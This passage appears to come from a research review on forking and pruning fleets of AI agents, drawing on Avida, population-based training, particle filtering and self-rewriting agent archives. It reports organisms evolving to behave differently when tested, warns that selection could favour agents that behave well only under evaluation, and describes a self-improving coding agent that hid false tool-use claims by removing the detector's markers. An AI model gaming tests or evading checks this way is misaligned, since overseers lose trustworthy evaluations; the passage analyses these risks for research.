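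Small populations face another problem, because slightly harmful mutations can spread in them by chance. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, a 2017 Avida study, Thomas LaBar and Christoph Adami found that fewer of the possible mutations were slightly harmful in organisms from small populations than in organisms from large ones. Selection removes severely harmful mutations even from a small population, but slightly harmful ones can build up until a type falls from its fitness peak. Small populations therefore kept their fitness only on peaks where most harmful mutations were severe. A fleet of twenty agents is far smaller than any of the Avida populations above. In such a fleet, a prompt that fails completely when badly edited may outlast one that gets slightly worse with each edit, because selection removes the broken copies.

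### Mutation rates that evolve too low

Organisms can also differ in how often their copies mutate. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) tested whether selection finds the best mutation rate for long-term progress when that rate is heritable. To find the best rate, they first held it constant at 15 levels, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome, and evolved 50 populations at each for about 15,000 generations. The populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome reached the highest fitness.

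The team then let the mutation rate evolve. It ended far below the best level whether it started above or below it. In populations that started at 10 mutations per genome, the rate fell past the best level. Their final fitness averaged 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 14.5 for populations held at the best rate. Changing the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions and the way the rate could change did not alter the outcome.

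In the short term, mutations mostly do harm. Clune and colleagues ran contests between two organisms that differed only in mutation rate: one had the rate that was best in the long term, and the other never mutated. The one that never mutated drove the other extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations. It could not improve further, but its rival died out before finding an improvement that would have made up for all its failed copies.

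The team suspected that this depended on how hard improvements were to find. They built a simplified landscape in which an organism's fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction it had, and the best number changed periodically. When every step towards the new best number raised fitness, mutation rates evolved close to the best long-term rate. When organisms first had to cross a wide range of unfit numbers, called a *valley* in the fitness landscape, mutation rates evolved far too low. Wider valleys mean a longer wait for the next improvement.

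Agents that control how much their forks may change could also evolve to allow less change, and language models under selection have switched off their own mutation. An operator who judges forks after every round rewards agents that change little, unless most changes are useful right away. To keep lineages exploring, the operator could set the amount of change instead of leaving it to the agents, as Clune and colleagues did in the populations that did best, or judge lineages over several rounds.

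### Self-copying programs from a random soup

Ray's and Lenski's teams both began with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a "soup" of random programs. In experiments of this kind, the system repeatedly joins two programs, runs the combined code, which can overwrite any part of itself, and separates the halves again. Eventually a program appears that copies itself over its partner, and its copies take over the soup.

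Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that encounters between programs are not an especially good way of discovering self-copying programs. In their soup, about 5 million programs appeared before the first one that could copy itself. Generating programs purely at random took 29 million on average, but 450,000 were enough when the team drew half the characters at random from the working instructions and half from the meaningless ones. Encounters were necessary only for a self-copying program to spread. Soup experiments are therefore better evidence about which copying programs win than about how copying begins.

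In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup of 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 areas. Each area had its own polynomial (a formula such as x² + 3x) for programs to calculate. A program that passed a test on three inputs always got a chance to meet a partner, while one that failed got a chance only 30 per cent of the time. A program still needed its own copying code to reproduce, because passing the test did not copy it.

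The first successful copying programs used a long chain of instructions that moved two bytes at a time. The chain filled all 32 bytes, so as these programs spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later, programs that used a single instruction to copy a whole block took over. This method took up only a few bytes, which left room for solving the task.

The compact programs also won when the team removed the effect of the tasks, but they took longer. Cicala and colleagues attribute this win to robustness, since compact programs kept working after mutations more often than the long chains did. The team then removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives. A slower kind of copying loop consistently took over instead when there were tasks, but failed to do so within ten million rounds without them. Memory for useful work was limited, which favoured copying code that took up little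 of it.

The operator's software copies the agent, so forks don't carry copying code. But an agent that passes on its conversation or notes faces a similar limit, because the notes take up context that its successors could use for the task. Lineages with short, reliable notes could therefore gain an advantage.

Cicala and colleagues also added a direct penalty for using processor time. If a program passed the test, each step it had used reduced its chance of meeting a partner. The programs solved as many tasks as before but in fewer steps, mainly because they evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer.

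The same study adds to Lenski and colleagues' finding about rewarded steps. When each population of 524,288 programs worked on a single polynomial, the populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the easiest. Giving partial credit for answers close to the right one made no significant difference. Populations did much better when programs worked on all 32 tasks in separate areas and 5 per cent of encounters drew a partner from the whole soup, because solutions to easy tasks became starting points for harder ones. With no exchange between areas, programs solved only the simplest polynomials. When 50 per cent of encounters drew from the whole soup, they solved fewer hard ones than at 5 per cent. Partial credit therefore has to reward parts that are useful for the final goal, and rewarding closeness to the right answer may not do this.

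### Programs that behave differently in a test

A few programs in Cicala and colleagues' soup evolved to behave differently in the test and in encounters with other programs. One storage location held the input during the test, a number from 0 to 15, but always held zero during an encounter. These programs checked that location and stopped only if it held anything other than zero. This let them solve the task quickly in the test without running their copying code, which they still ran when they met a partner. They remained a minority but became more common as the charge for processor time rose.

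In that case the programs still did what the test was meant to measure, but an older case from Avida is more troubling. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes how Ofria tried to stop the programs in a population from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

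Copying speeds levelled off and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main population.

Ofria next gave the test random inputs like those in the main population. Organisms then evolved that used the random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing, and could still benefit from them later if it passed. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speed in the main population and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

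The test removed every fast copier that behaved the same way in both places, which left those that didn't. The organisms did not understand the test or intend to cheat. The same could happen to an operator who prunes agents for bad behaviour in an evaluation but forks them for results in real work. This rule favours any heritable difference that makes agents behave well only when they see signs of an evaluation, and a language model can detect far more signs than a fixed set of inputs. Randomising the test removed the most obvious sign but still let through organisms that misbehaved only some of the time, so one clean evaluation is weak evidence about how an agent that acts at random will behave.

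### Differences between digital organisms and AI agents

Mutations in Avida mostly change one instruction at a time, at random. A language model that rewrites a prompt can change all of it at once and can aim for an improvement, so it may cross a fitness valley in one step where random mutation would take thousands of generations. This weakens two of the results as predictions about agents. Lineages of agents may reach a hard goal without a reward for every step, and selection may not push their rate of change as low if many of the changes help immediately. Experiments with digital organisms cannot show how often rewritten prompts improve an agent.

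The organisms' tasks are also much simpler. An organism that can perform EQU does so almost every time, and Avida recognises a correct answer without error. But an agent's score on a long programming task depends partly on luck, as Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs showed. Selection among agents would therefore usually be slower per round than in Avida, and drift would matter more.

Copying a digital organism takes almost no computation, so Lenski and colleagues could run 3,600 organisms for about 16,000 generations and repeat this 50 times. If each round of an agent experiment took an hour, 16,000 rounds would take almost two years. Cai and colleagues' agents went through three rounds of selection in groups of four. Results that took thousands of generations to appear in Avida provide little evidence about such short runs.

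This difference is less reassuring when it comes to exploits. Ray had to run blind mutation for a very long time before he found the program that reserved twice the memory it needed. A language model that can read the rule for allocating compute might use the same trick in its first rewrite, and selection could then spread it.

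## Engineered searches that copy the best agents and drop the worst

Engineers also deliberately copy and discard agents to get a better result from the same compute. They can measure the effect of copying by comparing the result with that of agents that have an equal budget but never copy one another.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that trains many networks side by side. It also adjusts the settings of the training process, such as the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes a network's weights. One common version works as follows:

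1. Each network starts with its own random weights and randomly chosen settings.
2. All the networks train for a while, and the program scores them.
3. Each network in the bottom 20 per cent replaces its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20 per cent.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

Truncation selection copies the best agents and drops the worst. Here, each copy also inherits everything its parent has learned, including the results of good luck. On fifteen 3D game levels, the best of forty networks averaged 106 per cent of human performance with this method, compared with 93 per cent when the networks trained separately.

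Small populations gained much less. On the Atari game Amidar, ten networks did no better with copying than without it (1,511 points with copying and 1,742 without, with a lot of variation between runs). With eighty networks, copying raised the best score from 2,055 to 3,018. In both family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues published, every final network descended from a single initial one, although several lineages lasted a long time.

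### The bias towards quick gains

Selection after every short round of training favours changes that raise the score quickly. Lowering the learning rate usually does this, because a network can then fine-tune the solution it already has, but it also makes a better solution harder to find.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In a population of fifty networks, the learning rate fell almost from the start. A new network trained on the resulting schedule got 71.7 per cent of test images right, compared with 76.6 per cent for one trained on a hand-tuned schedule.

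Their correction splits the population into groups. Networks in one group still compete on current score. To judge a network in another group, the program copies its weights into a separate "evaluator" and trains the evaluator with the settings of the first group's best network. The faster the evaluator improves, the higher the original network ranks. This assumes that when two networks have similar scores and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. If the evaluator overtakes the first group's best network, that network copies the evaluator's weights.

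The corrected method reached 76.5 per cent, but 18 of its 50 networks were only evaluators. The extra work was worthwhile in this case, since even a version with 22 networks in total reached 76.0 per cent.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, showed that the bias can take a long time to become visible. They trained 32 networks to control simulated bodies and selected among them after every million steps. The table compares these networks with 32 that trained separately with random settings, and with the team's own method. Higher scores are better.

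| Task | Separate, 50 million steps | Copying, 50 million | Separate, 1 billion | Copying, 1 billion | New method, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

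On Walker2D, the copying population led at 50 million steps but barely improved over the next 950 million, so an operator who stopped the comparison early would have chosen the wrong method.

Doulazmi and colleagues then kept all the settings fixed, so the networks could copy only weights. On some tasks the copying population still did worse than networks trained separately, which means that repeated copying alone had removed too much variety. On Walker2D and HalfCheetah the copying population did better, so on those tasks selection on the settings had caused the harm.

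The new method has four groups of eight networks and applies selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. If a network in a fast group does worse than one from a slower group, it can copy that network's weights and settings. A slow group can copy only weights from a fast group, because the fast group's settings may only be good for quick gains. Simply selecting less often also helped in most cases, but the best interval varied by task.

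Better guesses about which settings to try don't remove the bias toward short-term gains. Some versions of population-based training choose settings using a statistical model of what has worked so far, instead of changing them at random. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five versions and found that those with such a model tended to be greedier. They also showed that the mathematical guarantee for these versions applies to the schedule with the best short-term gains, which may not be the best schedule overall. A language model that rewrites prompts intelligently could likewise reach a short-sighted solution sooner if the operator judges each rewrite by its immediate score.

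Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, connect population-based training to the replicator equation. They prove that a very large population moves towards the best settings if there is a single best choice and selection is strong enough, but their result assumes that training settles between rounds of selection. Doulazmi and colleagues' networks still had much to learn when the program ranked them, so their scores then were a poor guide to their final performance.

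### Population-based training of language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight copies of a small language model. Each copy learned from tasks that software can check, such as puzzles and programming problems. Because scores on a small set of test questions are noisy, the team made replacement rare. They replaced a copy only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best copy by both at least 5 per cent of the best score and at least one standard deviation of the population's scores. If a copy in the bottom quarter trailed by less, the program changed its settings but kept its weights.

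On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the average copy solved 60.6 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent for eight copies trained separately with the same compute. The method also helped when all copies started with poor settings. On a puzzle benchmark, such copies averaged 40.9 per cent with separate training, 70.1 per cent with copying alone, and 76.4 per cent when the settings could change too.

An operator who needs only one good agent gains less from the method, because much of the improvement in the average comes from replacing failed copies. With well-chosen settings, the copy with the best validation score solved 78.1 per cent of the puzzles with the method and 78.0 per cent without it. On the harder test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the copy picked the same way scored 64.2 per cent with the method and 68.4 per cent with separate training.

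Because copies train at different speeds, Xu and colleagues' program compared them at equal running time. Ranking their latest results would have favoured copies that had used more compute. On the puzzles, selection then favoured large changes based on noisy, low-compute estimates early in training, and more careful updates that used more compute later. This fits the theory that counting agents' compute use against them rewards success per unit of compute.

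Selection can also act on how an agent takes the test. The copies could change how randomly they chose their words, a setting that affected only their answers to test questions. When the team fixed this setting on the reasoning tasks, the average score fell from 60.6 to 58.6 per cent. A repeat of the full method scored 59.8, so part of the drop may be chance.

### Copying half-finished answers

A program can also fork and prune a language model's answer while the model is still writing it. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, did this for mathematical problems with *particle filtering*, a form of sequential Monte Carlo. Each unfinished answer is called a *trace*:

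1. The model writes the first step of several traces separately.
2. A second model, trained to judge unfinished reasoning, gives each trace a score.
3. The program turns the scores into weights that add up to one. A trace with score s gets a weight proportional to exp(s).
4. It draws a new set of traces at random according to these weights, so that good traces may appear several times and poor ones may disappear.
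5. The model adds a step to every trace, and the process repeats until all are complete.

Beam search always keeps the top-scoring traces instead. The judging model makes mistakes, and a strict cut favours traces that the model scores too highly. Puri and colleagues report that accuracy rose 4 to 16 times as fast with added compute under particle filtering as under searches with strict cuts. They tested small models on mathematics, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to long agent tasks.

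Even random drawing can quickly reduce variety. Suppose there are eight traces with the following scores:

| Number of traces | Score | Weight of each | Expected copies of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 47% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 17% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.4% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9% | 0.07 |

The usual measure of how much variety remains is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared weights)

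The squared weights add up to 0.29, so the effective sample size is 3.4. It would be 8 if the weights were equal and 1 if one trace had all the weight. On average, only 3.8 of the eight traces leave any copies.

The sum of squared weights is also the probability that two new traces are copies of the same parent. If the weights are this uneven at each of ten steps, the chance that two final traces descend from different first steps is 0.71 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. All eight final traces therefore descend from a single first step at least 87 per cent of the time, and if that step contains an error, all eight answers inherit it. Even with equal weights, two final traces would share a first step 74 per cent of the time through drift alone.

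*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that performance closely follows the effective sample size. When variety is low, its method divides all the scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the weights more even. In the example, a temperature of 2 raises the effective sample size from 3.4 to 5.9. The method also looks one step ahead before weighting a trace. With both changes, it performed significantly better than ordinary particle filtering at every number of traces tested.

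Another way to protect slow starters is to avoid counting an early lead twice. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) describes an algorithm that weights each trace by its current score divided by its previous score. Suppose one trace scores 0.8 twice, while another scores 0.4 and then 0.8. The first gets twice as many copies after the first step, but the second gets twice the weight after the next, so both end up with the same expected number of copies. If the weights were the current scores, the first would keep its two-to-one lead even though both traces now have the same score. Puri and colleagues' program scores the whole unfinished answer each time, so it also counts an early lead more than once.

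### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

In the searches so far, a lineage disappears when its last copy does, unless the program has saved it. Other searches keep an archive of past agents, any of which can become a parent again. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of this kind for coding agents. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version tests its changes instead:

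1. The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
3. The parent changes its own code, such as its tools or the way it organises its work. The weights of the language model stay the same.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the program discards it.

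On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The researchers also reported that one agent gamed its score. They had asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and measured this with software that looked for certain markers in the agents' records. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the false claims undetected. Archiving doesn't prevent this, because an agent that games the scoring software still appears to be an excellent candidate for producing new agents.

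Scores can mislead even when no agent has cheated, because an agent that programs well may produce poor successors. Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025 to address this problem. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, then uses the pooled success rate to choose which agent reproduces next.

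The system allows for uncertainty through *Thompson sampling*, in which the program randomly draws a plausible success rate for each lineage and picks the lineage with the highest draw. Suppose lineage A has solved 4 of 10 tasks and lineage B has solved 6 of 10. If all success rates were equally plausible beforehand, the program picks B about 80 per cent of the time. With 40 and 60 successes out of 100, it picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. These odds hold even if A's founder scored higher than B's.

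Pooled results are a practical substitute for Harris's lineage exponent, although they measure success on tests rather than growth in numbers. A mathematical result for the Huxley-Gödel Machine shows that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of this measure could imitate the theoretical Gödel machine. In practice, the program has to estimate the value, and for an agent with no descendants yet, it can use only the agent's own results.

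Later systems change what agents can inherit. In the Darwin version, people wrote a fixed procedure for choosing what each agent should improve, so selection can't act on that procedure. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes it part of the agent's editable code, so better ways of improving can also spread. This creates a risk seen in Avida, where selection on short-term results favoured organisms that changed too little. Giving older agents more chances to reproduce should reduce that risk.

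*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds experience sharing between agents, so a useful discovery can spread even if the agent that made it is not copied. As in Tierra, sharing makes it harder to tell which agent deserves credit for a good result. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases its changes on comparisons between agents.

### Keeping variety under a fixed budget

Researchers call it *premature convergence* when a population loses its variety before finding a good solution. The remedies all give compute to agents that don't currently look best.

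One remedy is to split the population into *islands*, groups that select among their own members and occasionally exchange them. Doulazmi and colleagues' four groups did better with exchange than without it, as did the islands in Cicala and colleagues' soup. But each island needs enough members for selection to work, and splitting eight agents into four islands would leave only two in each. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, say that such a split seems infeasible for small populations.

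One version of population-based training, meant for an operator with enough compute for only eight full training runs, uses restarts. When progress slows, half of the networks start again with random weights and lose everything they have learned. The other half get weakened copies of the best weights with noise added, and the program selects less often from then on. Across eight tasks, this method matched or beat five earlier versions of population-based training on average, without a larger budget.

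*Niching* methods make an agent less likely to reproduce if many others resemble it. One way is to divide each agent's score by the number of similar agents. Suppose one type scores 80, another scores 30, and there are twelve slots. As with the limited rewards in Avida, the two types reach a balance, at about nine of the first and three of the second. The average score is then about 67, compared with 80 if the first type filled every slot. The lower average is worthwhile only if the second type leads to something useful, such as a better agent.

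*Novelty search* chooses parents for being different from earlier agents, whether or not they score well. If an operator reserves a quarter of all forks for novel agents, those agents get a quarter of the budget even in rounds where being different brings no benefit. The operator also needs a good measure of difference, because two prompts can be worded differently but lead to the same behaviour. Comparing their text would reward superficial changes.

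*Lexicase selection* protects specialists by considering tests one at a time, in random order. To choose each parent, the program goes through the tests and keeps only the remaining agents that did best on each, until one is left. Suppose agent A passes tests 1 to 8 out of ten, B passes tests 1 to 7, and C passes only tests 9 and 10. C becomes the parent whenever test 9 or 10 is considered first, which happens 20 per cent of the time. A is chosen the other 80 per cent of the time. B is never chosen, despite having the second-highest total, because A passes every test that B does, plus test 8.

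Lexicase selection needs no extra runs if every agent already takes every test. But an agent that passes a test few others pass can become a parent from that one result, even if it passed by luck. If agents were as inconsistent as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, the operator would have to repeat the tests, and running each test five times would take five times as much compute.

An archive uses less compute because a stored agent takes up disk space but no processor time until the operator forks it and tests the result. Xu and colleagues' program had a similar safeguard that let a failing copy take its weights from any of up to ten earlier saved states that had scored at least as well as the current best. For a fleet of about a dozen agents, an archive combined with a strict replacement rule is probably the best place to start, since neither requires splitting the fleet into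 smaller groups.

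## Multi-agent learning in which successful groups grow

In most engineered searches, agents compete for slots but don't affect one another's scores, since a programming task is equally hard no matter which other agents are in the population. In some simulated worlds, however, agents crowd, feed or kill one another, so which traits succeed depends on which other agents are present.

### Groups that grow with their returns

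Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to agents that learn from rewards:

1. Each agent belongs to a *species*, whose members all use the same neural network.
2. The program distributes each species over *islands*, which are separate copies of one game.
3. The agents play for a fixed number of steps, and the program averages each species' rewards on each island.
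4. It raises a species' share on islands where its members did better than average and lowers it on the others.
5. It uses the experience of all members to train the species' network.

For step 4, the program keeps a weight for each island and makes the shares proportional to exp(weight). The rule is:

change in weight = α × share × (reward + bonus − average of reward + bonus)

bonus = −η × ln(share)

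Suppose a species is split evenly between two islands and earns 12 points on one and 8 on the other. With α = 0.1, the better island's share rises to 55 per cent. The bonus grows as a share shrinks, so a few members always stay on poor islands. With η = 1.5 and fixed rewards, the worse island would keep about 6.5 per cent of the species. In practice, rewards often fall as an island fills up.

The total number of agents in each species is constant, which Leibo and colleagues call "conservation of compute". A group can therefore grow on one island only if the species shrinks elsewhere, and no species can displace another. Success still affects what agents learn, because an island with a tenth of a species' members supplies a tenth of that species' training.

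In a game called Clamity, agents start as swimming larvae in the middle of a map. They can settle at any time, after which they grow a shell and can't move. The shell filters food, but not if it touches another agent's shell. An agent that settles at once gets a modest amount of food, and one that settles by a nutrient patch more than ten steps away gets more. An agent that learned alone always settled at once, because each step of swimming left it with less food unless it reached a patch. When it got extra reward for finding things it had failed to predict, it reached a patch only occasionally.

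Swimming away from a crowd helped immediately because it kept shells apart. As agents spread out, some reached the patches, and their species learned to go there. Its members still went there when tested alone.

Groups on the best islands usually levelled off at about 32 agents, so the team also trained agents in fixed groups of 32. These agents found the patches too, but apparently less reliably, and later went back to settling immediately. Crowding therefore seems to explain most of the result, though changing group sizes may have made it last.

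Another game had two kinds of shrub that suppressed each other's growth. Agents earned more for each consecutive shrub of the same kind they ate, up to 250 points, but only 1 point when they switched kinds. Agents that ate one kind therefore helped those that ate the other. Four species of 240 agents earned more than one species of 960, both in total and per agent. The single species had to learn both diets, and a rule for choosing between them, with one network. Forks with identical weights and prompts may have the same difficulty dividing up work.

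Four species also did better when one diet yielded at most 8 points and the other 250. Specialists in the poorer diet scored far fewer points, but the others needed them.

### Worlds without episodes or scores

Leibo and colleagues' program restarts the game after every episode and adjusts the group sizes itself. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, used neither restarts nor program-set group sizes. Up to 1,000 agents lived on a grid of 80,000 cells for a million steps. Food grew mostly next to other food, so overeating could leave an area with none.

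An agent had to eat about once every 40 steps to keep its energy steady. If it kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps, it produced a child with slightly mutated weights. It died after 200 steps without enough energy, or at age 650 steps, so it could have at most four children. Eating more than enough brought no extra children, whereas truncation selection on food eaten would have favoured the agents that ate the most.

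In one run, the first agents travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they met. After about 200,000 steps, food had become scarcer, and agents that stayed beside a patch and let it regrow became common. Both types then coexisted. An earlier study in a similar world ended with a single strategy, but its agents reproduced according to a fitness score and had simpler networks. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

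The team tested 50 agents from the end of this run. Nine of them ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the test allowed reproduction, so that newcomers appeared, agents ate more at first and then slowed down again. Agents with the same weights could therefore eat greedily or with restraint, depending on which other agents were present. Hamon and colleagues suggest that restraint may have spread because children live next to their parents, but they didn't test this. Restraint may also spread without relatives' help, because an agent that spares food keeps some for itself.

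Results differed a lot between runs. In another run, agents stripped the patches and travellers dominated throughout. In three of the five runs, the population collapsed.

More recent studies vary the food supply. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) slowed the regrowth of food until every population died out, so lineages competed on a shrinking budget. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language model agents had plentiful food, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most reproduced as soon as they had roughly the minimum energy to do so, while others saved up first. Since few agents died, there was little selection against either approach.

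Agents in these worlds compete for food, but computing time can be scarce too. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) let foraging programs run only one to six instructions per turn. Selection removed useless instructions that took up part of a turn. But in one setting, every program died in its first turn, right after reproducing, so any later code never ran. Useless code spread there because it made mutations less likely to hit a vital instruction. Each mutation changed one place in the program, so it always hit a vital instruction in a program of two instructions, but only about 7 per cent of the time in a program of 27. When each instruction instead had its own chance of mutating, long programs lost their advantage. If one sentence of each fork's prompt is reworded, selection could likewise favour padded prompts.

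Stevenson also found programs that had lost the instruction to reproduce. They did slightly better than fertile programs but left no descendants. They remained in the population because mutation kept producing new ones.

### Sensors and world size

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard study led by Aaron Walsman, examined when useful behaviour evolves and lasts. Its agents needed water, energy and "biomass", a material that every new agent requires. They had no rewards to learn from, and their networks changed only by mutation when they reproduced.

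On a map with a beach, agents without a compass wandered inland, couldn't find their way back to water and died. Their biomass stayed on land, so the population in the water shrank. Agents with a compass often evolved to fetch the biomass and return to the water, which the team called mining. The table shows in how many of four runs mining occurred and in how many the population died out within two million steps.

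| Map width (cells) | Starting agents | Compass: mining | Compass: died out | No compass: mining | No compass: died out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The team compared maps 128 and 512 cells wide in 192 runs. On the wider map, populations died out at about a twenty-fifth of the rate on the narrower one, and mining began at six times the rate. Having a compass raised the rate at which mining began about 35-fold, with a plausible range of 14 to 89.

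The larger map had sixteen times the area and sixteen times as many starting agents. Mining would have sixteen chances to appear in sixteen separate small worlds, so the sixfold rate alone is no reason to prefer one large world. This comparison is rough because the team counted mining only once biomass on land had fallen by 10 per cent, which takes more miners on a larger map. A stronger reason to prefer a large world is that its population is more likely to survive. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Walsman explains that a larger population has more time to recover from early accidents.

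A fleet of forks is usually much smaller than the smallest of these populations, but it can't die out in the same way if the operator refills every slot.

The team also compared sighted and blind agents in an ocean world where agents could attack one another. On the 512-cell map, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and blind ones 7,300. Sighted agents attacked in 1.5 per cent of steps and made 0.75 kills per attack, while blind agents attacked in 4.5 per cent of steps and made 0.38 kills per attack. By these averages, each sighted agent killed about a third less often than each blind one.

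Some blind populations had high kill rates, apparently because agents had gathered in clusters and one attack could hit several of them. On the 128-cell map, average population size ranged from 545 to 1,082 across the four blind runs, but only from 1,041 to 1,126 across the sighted ones. An operator who ran a single small blind world could easily have misjudged how well its agents would do.

### Leagues that keep old opponents

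When a strategy dies out in these worlds, selection no longer favours the ability to beat it. Suppose a fleet contains players of rock, paper and scissors, most of them rock. Paper spreads until rock is gone, and then scissors replaces paper. The fleet now plays only scissors, so it loses every game to a newcomer that plays rock. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a similar problem, in which a single agent that trains against itself can forget how to beat its earlier versions and cycle through the same strategies.

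DeepMind trained its agents for the strategy game StarCraft II in a *league*. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes twelve agents that kept learning while the program regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents. The league created almost 900 players in 44 days. The three main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents, 50 per cent against past players, and most of the rest against players they had forgotten how to beat and agents that had exploited their weaknesses.

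The program chose past opponents in proportion to (1 − win rate)^p, so agents played few games against easy ones. If p is 1 and an agent beats three opponents 100, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, it plays them in 0, 36 and 64 per cent of these games.

Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. An exploiter could be easy for other agents to beat, so ranking all agents by overall win rate might have removed it.

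The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones, which suggests that the league avoided cycling through the same strategies. The league still contained many cycles, which *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) found most often among players from the middle of training. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) still uses old opponents, training a poker agent against a league and a store of its own past versions.

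Keeping old opponents can also make separate runs more alike. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Programs evolved against a single opponent each beat only about 28 per cent of 294 programs written by people, though together they beat or matched 283. The team then required each new champion to fight all earlier ones. Over many rounds, champions beat a wider range of human programs, and champions from separate runs behaved more alike. But each new opponent had less influence as the list grew, so a long history makes a population slower to adapt to a new threat.

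### Large populations of learners

A population can also change because its members learn, without copying or pruning. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) described such populations with a single differential equation. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2026) simulated 200,000 learners that met in random pairs and adjusted their behaviour after every game. In some populations, the learners treated their opponent's behaviour as fixed, while in others they anticipated how the opponent would learn.

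The 2024 preprint of *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* reports that simple learners playing rock-paper-scissors split into three equal groups, each of which almost always played its own move. Agents that had nearly stopped trying other moves learned little about them, so all three groups survived without a league. Anticipatory learners all came to choose at random, which left no specialists.

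In Hawk-Dove, two doves get 1 point each, a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 points while the dove gets none, and two hawks fight and injure each other. If each hawk loses 1 point in a fight, hawks and doves earn the same when half the population are hawks. Both kinds of learner reached this balance by splitting into agents that almost always played hawk and agents that almost always played dove, but anticipating learners took longer.

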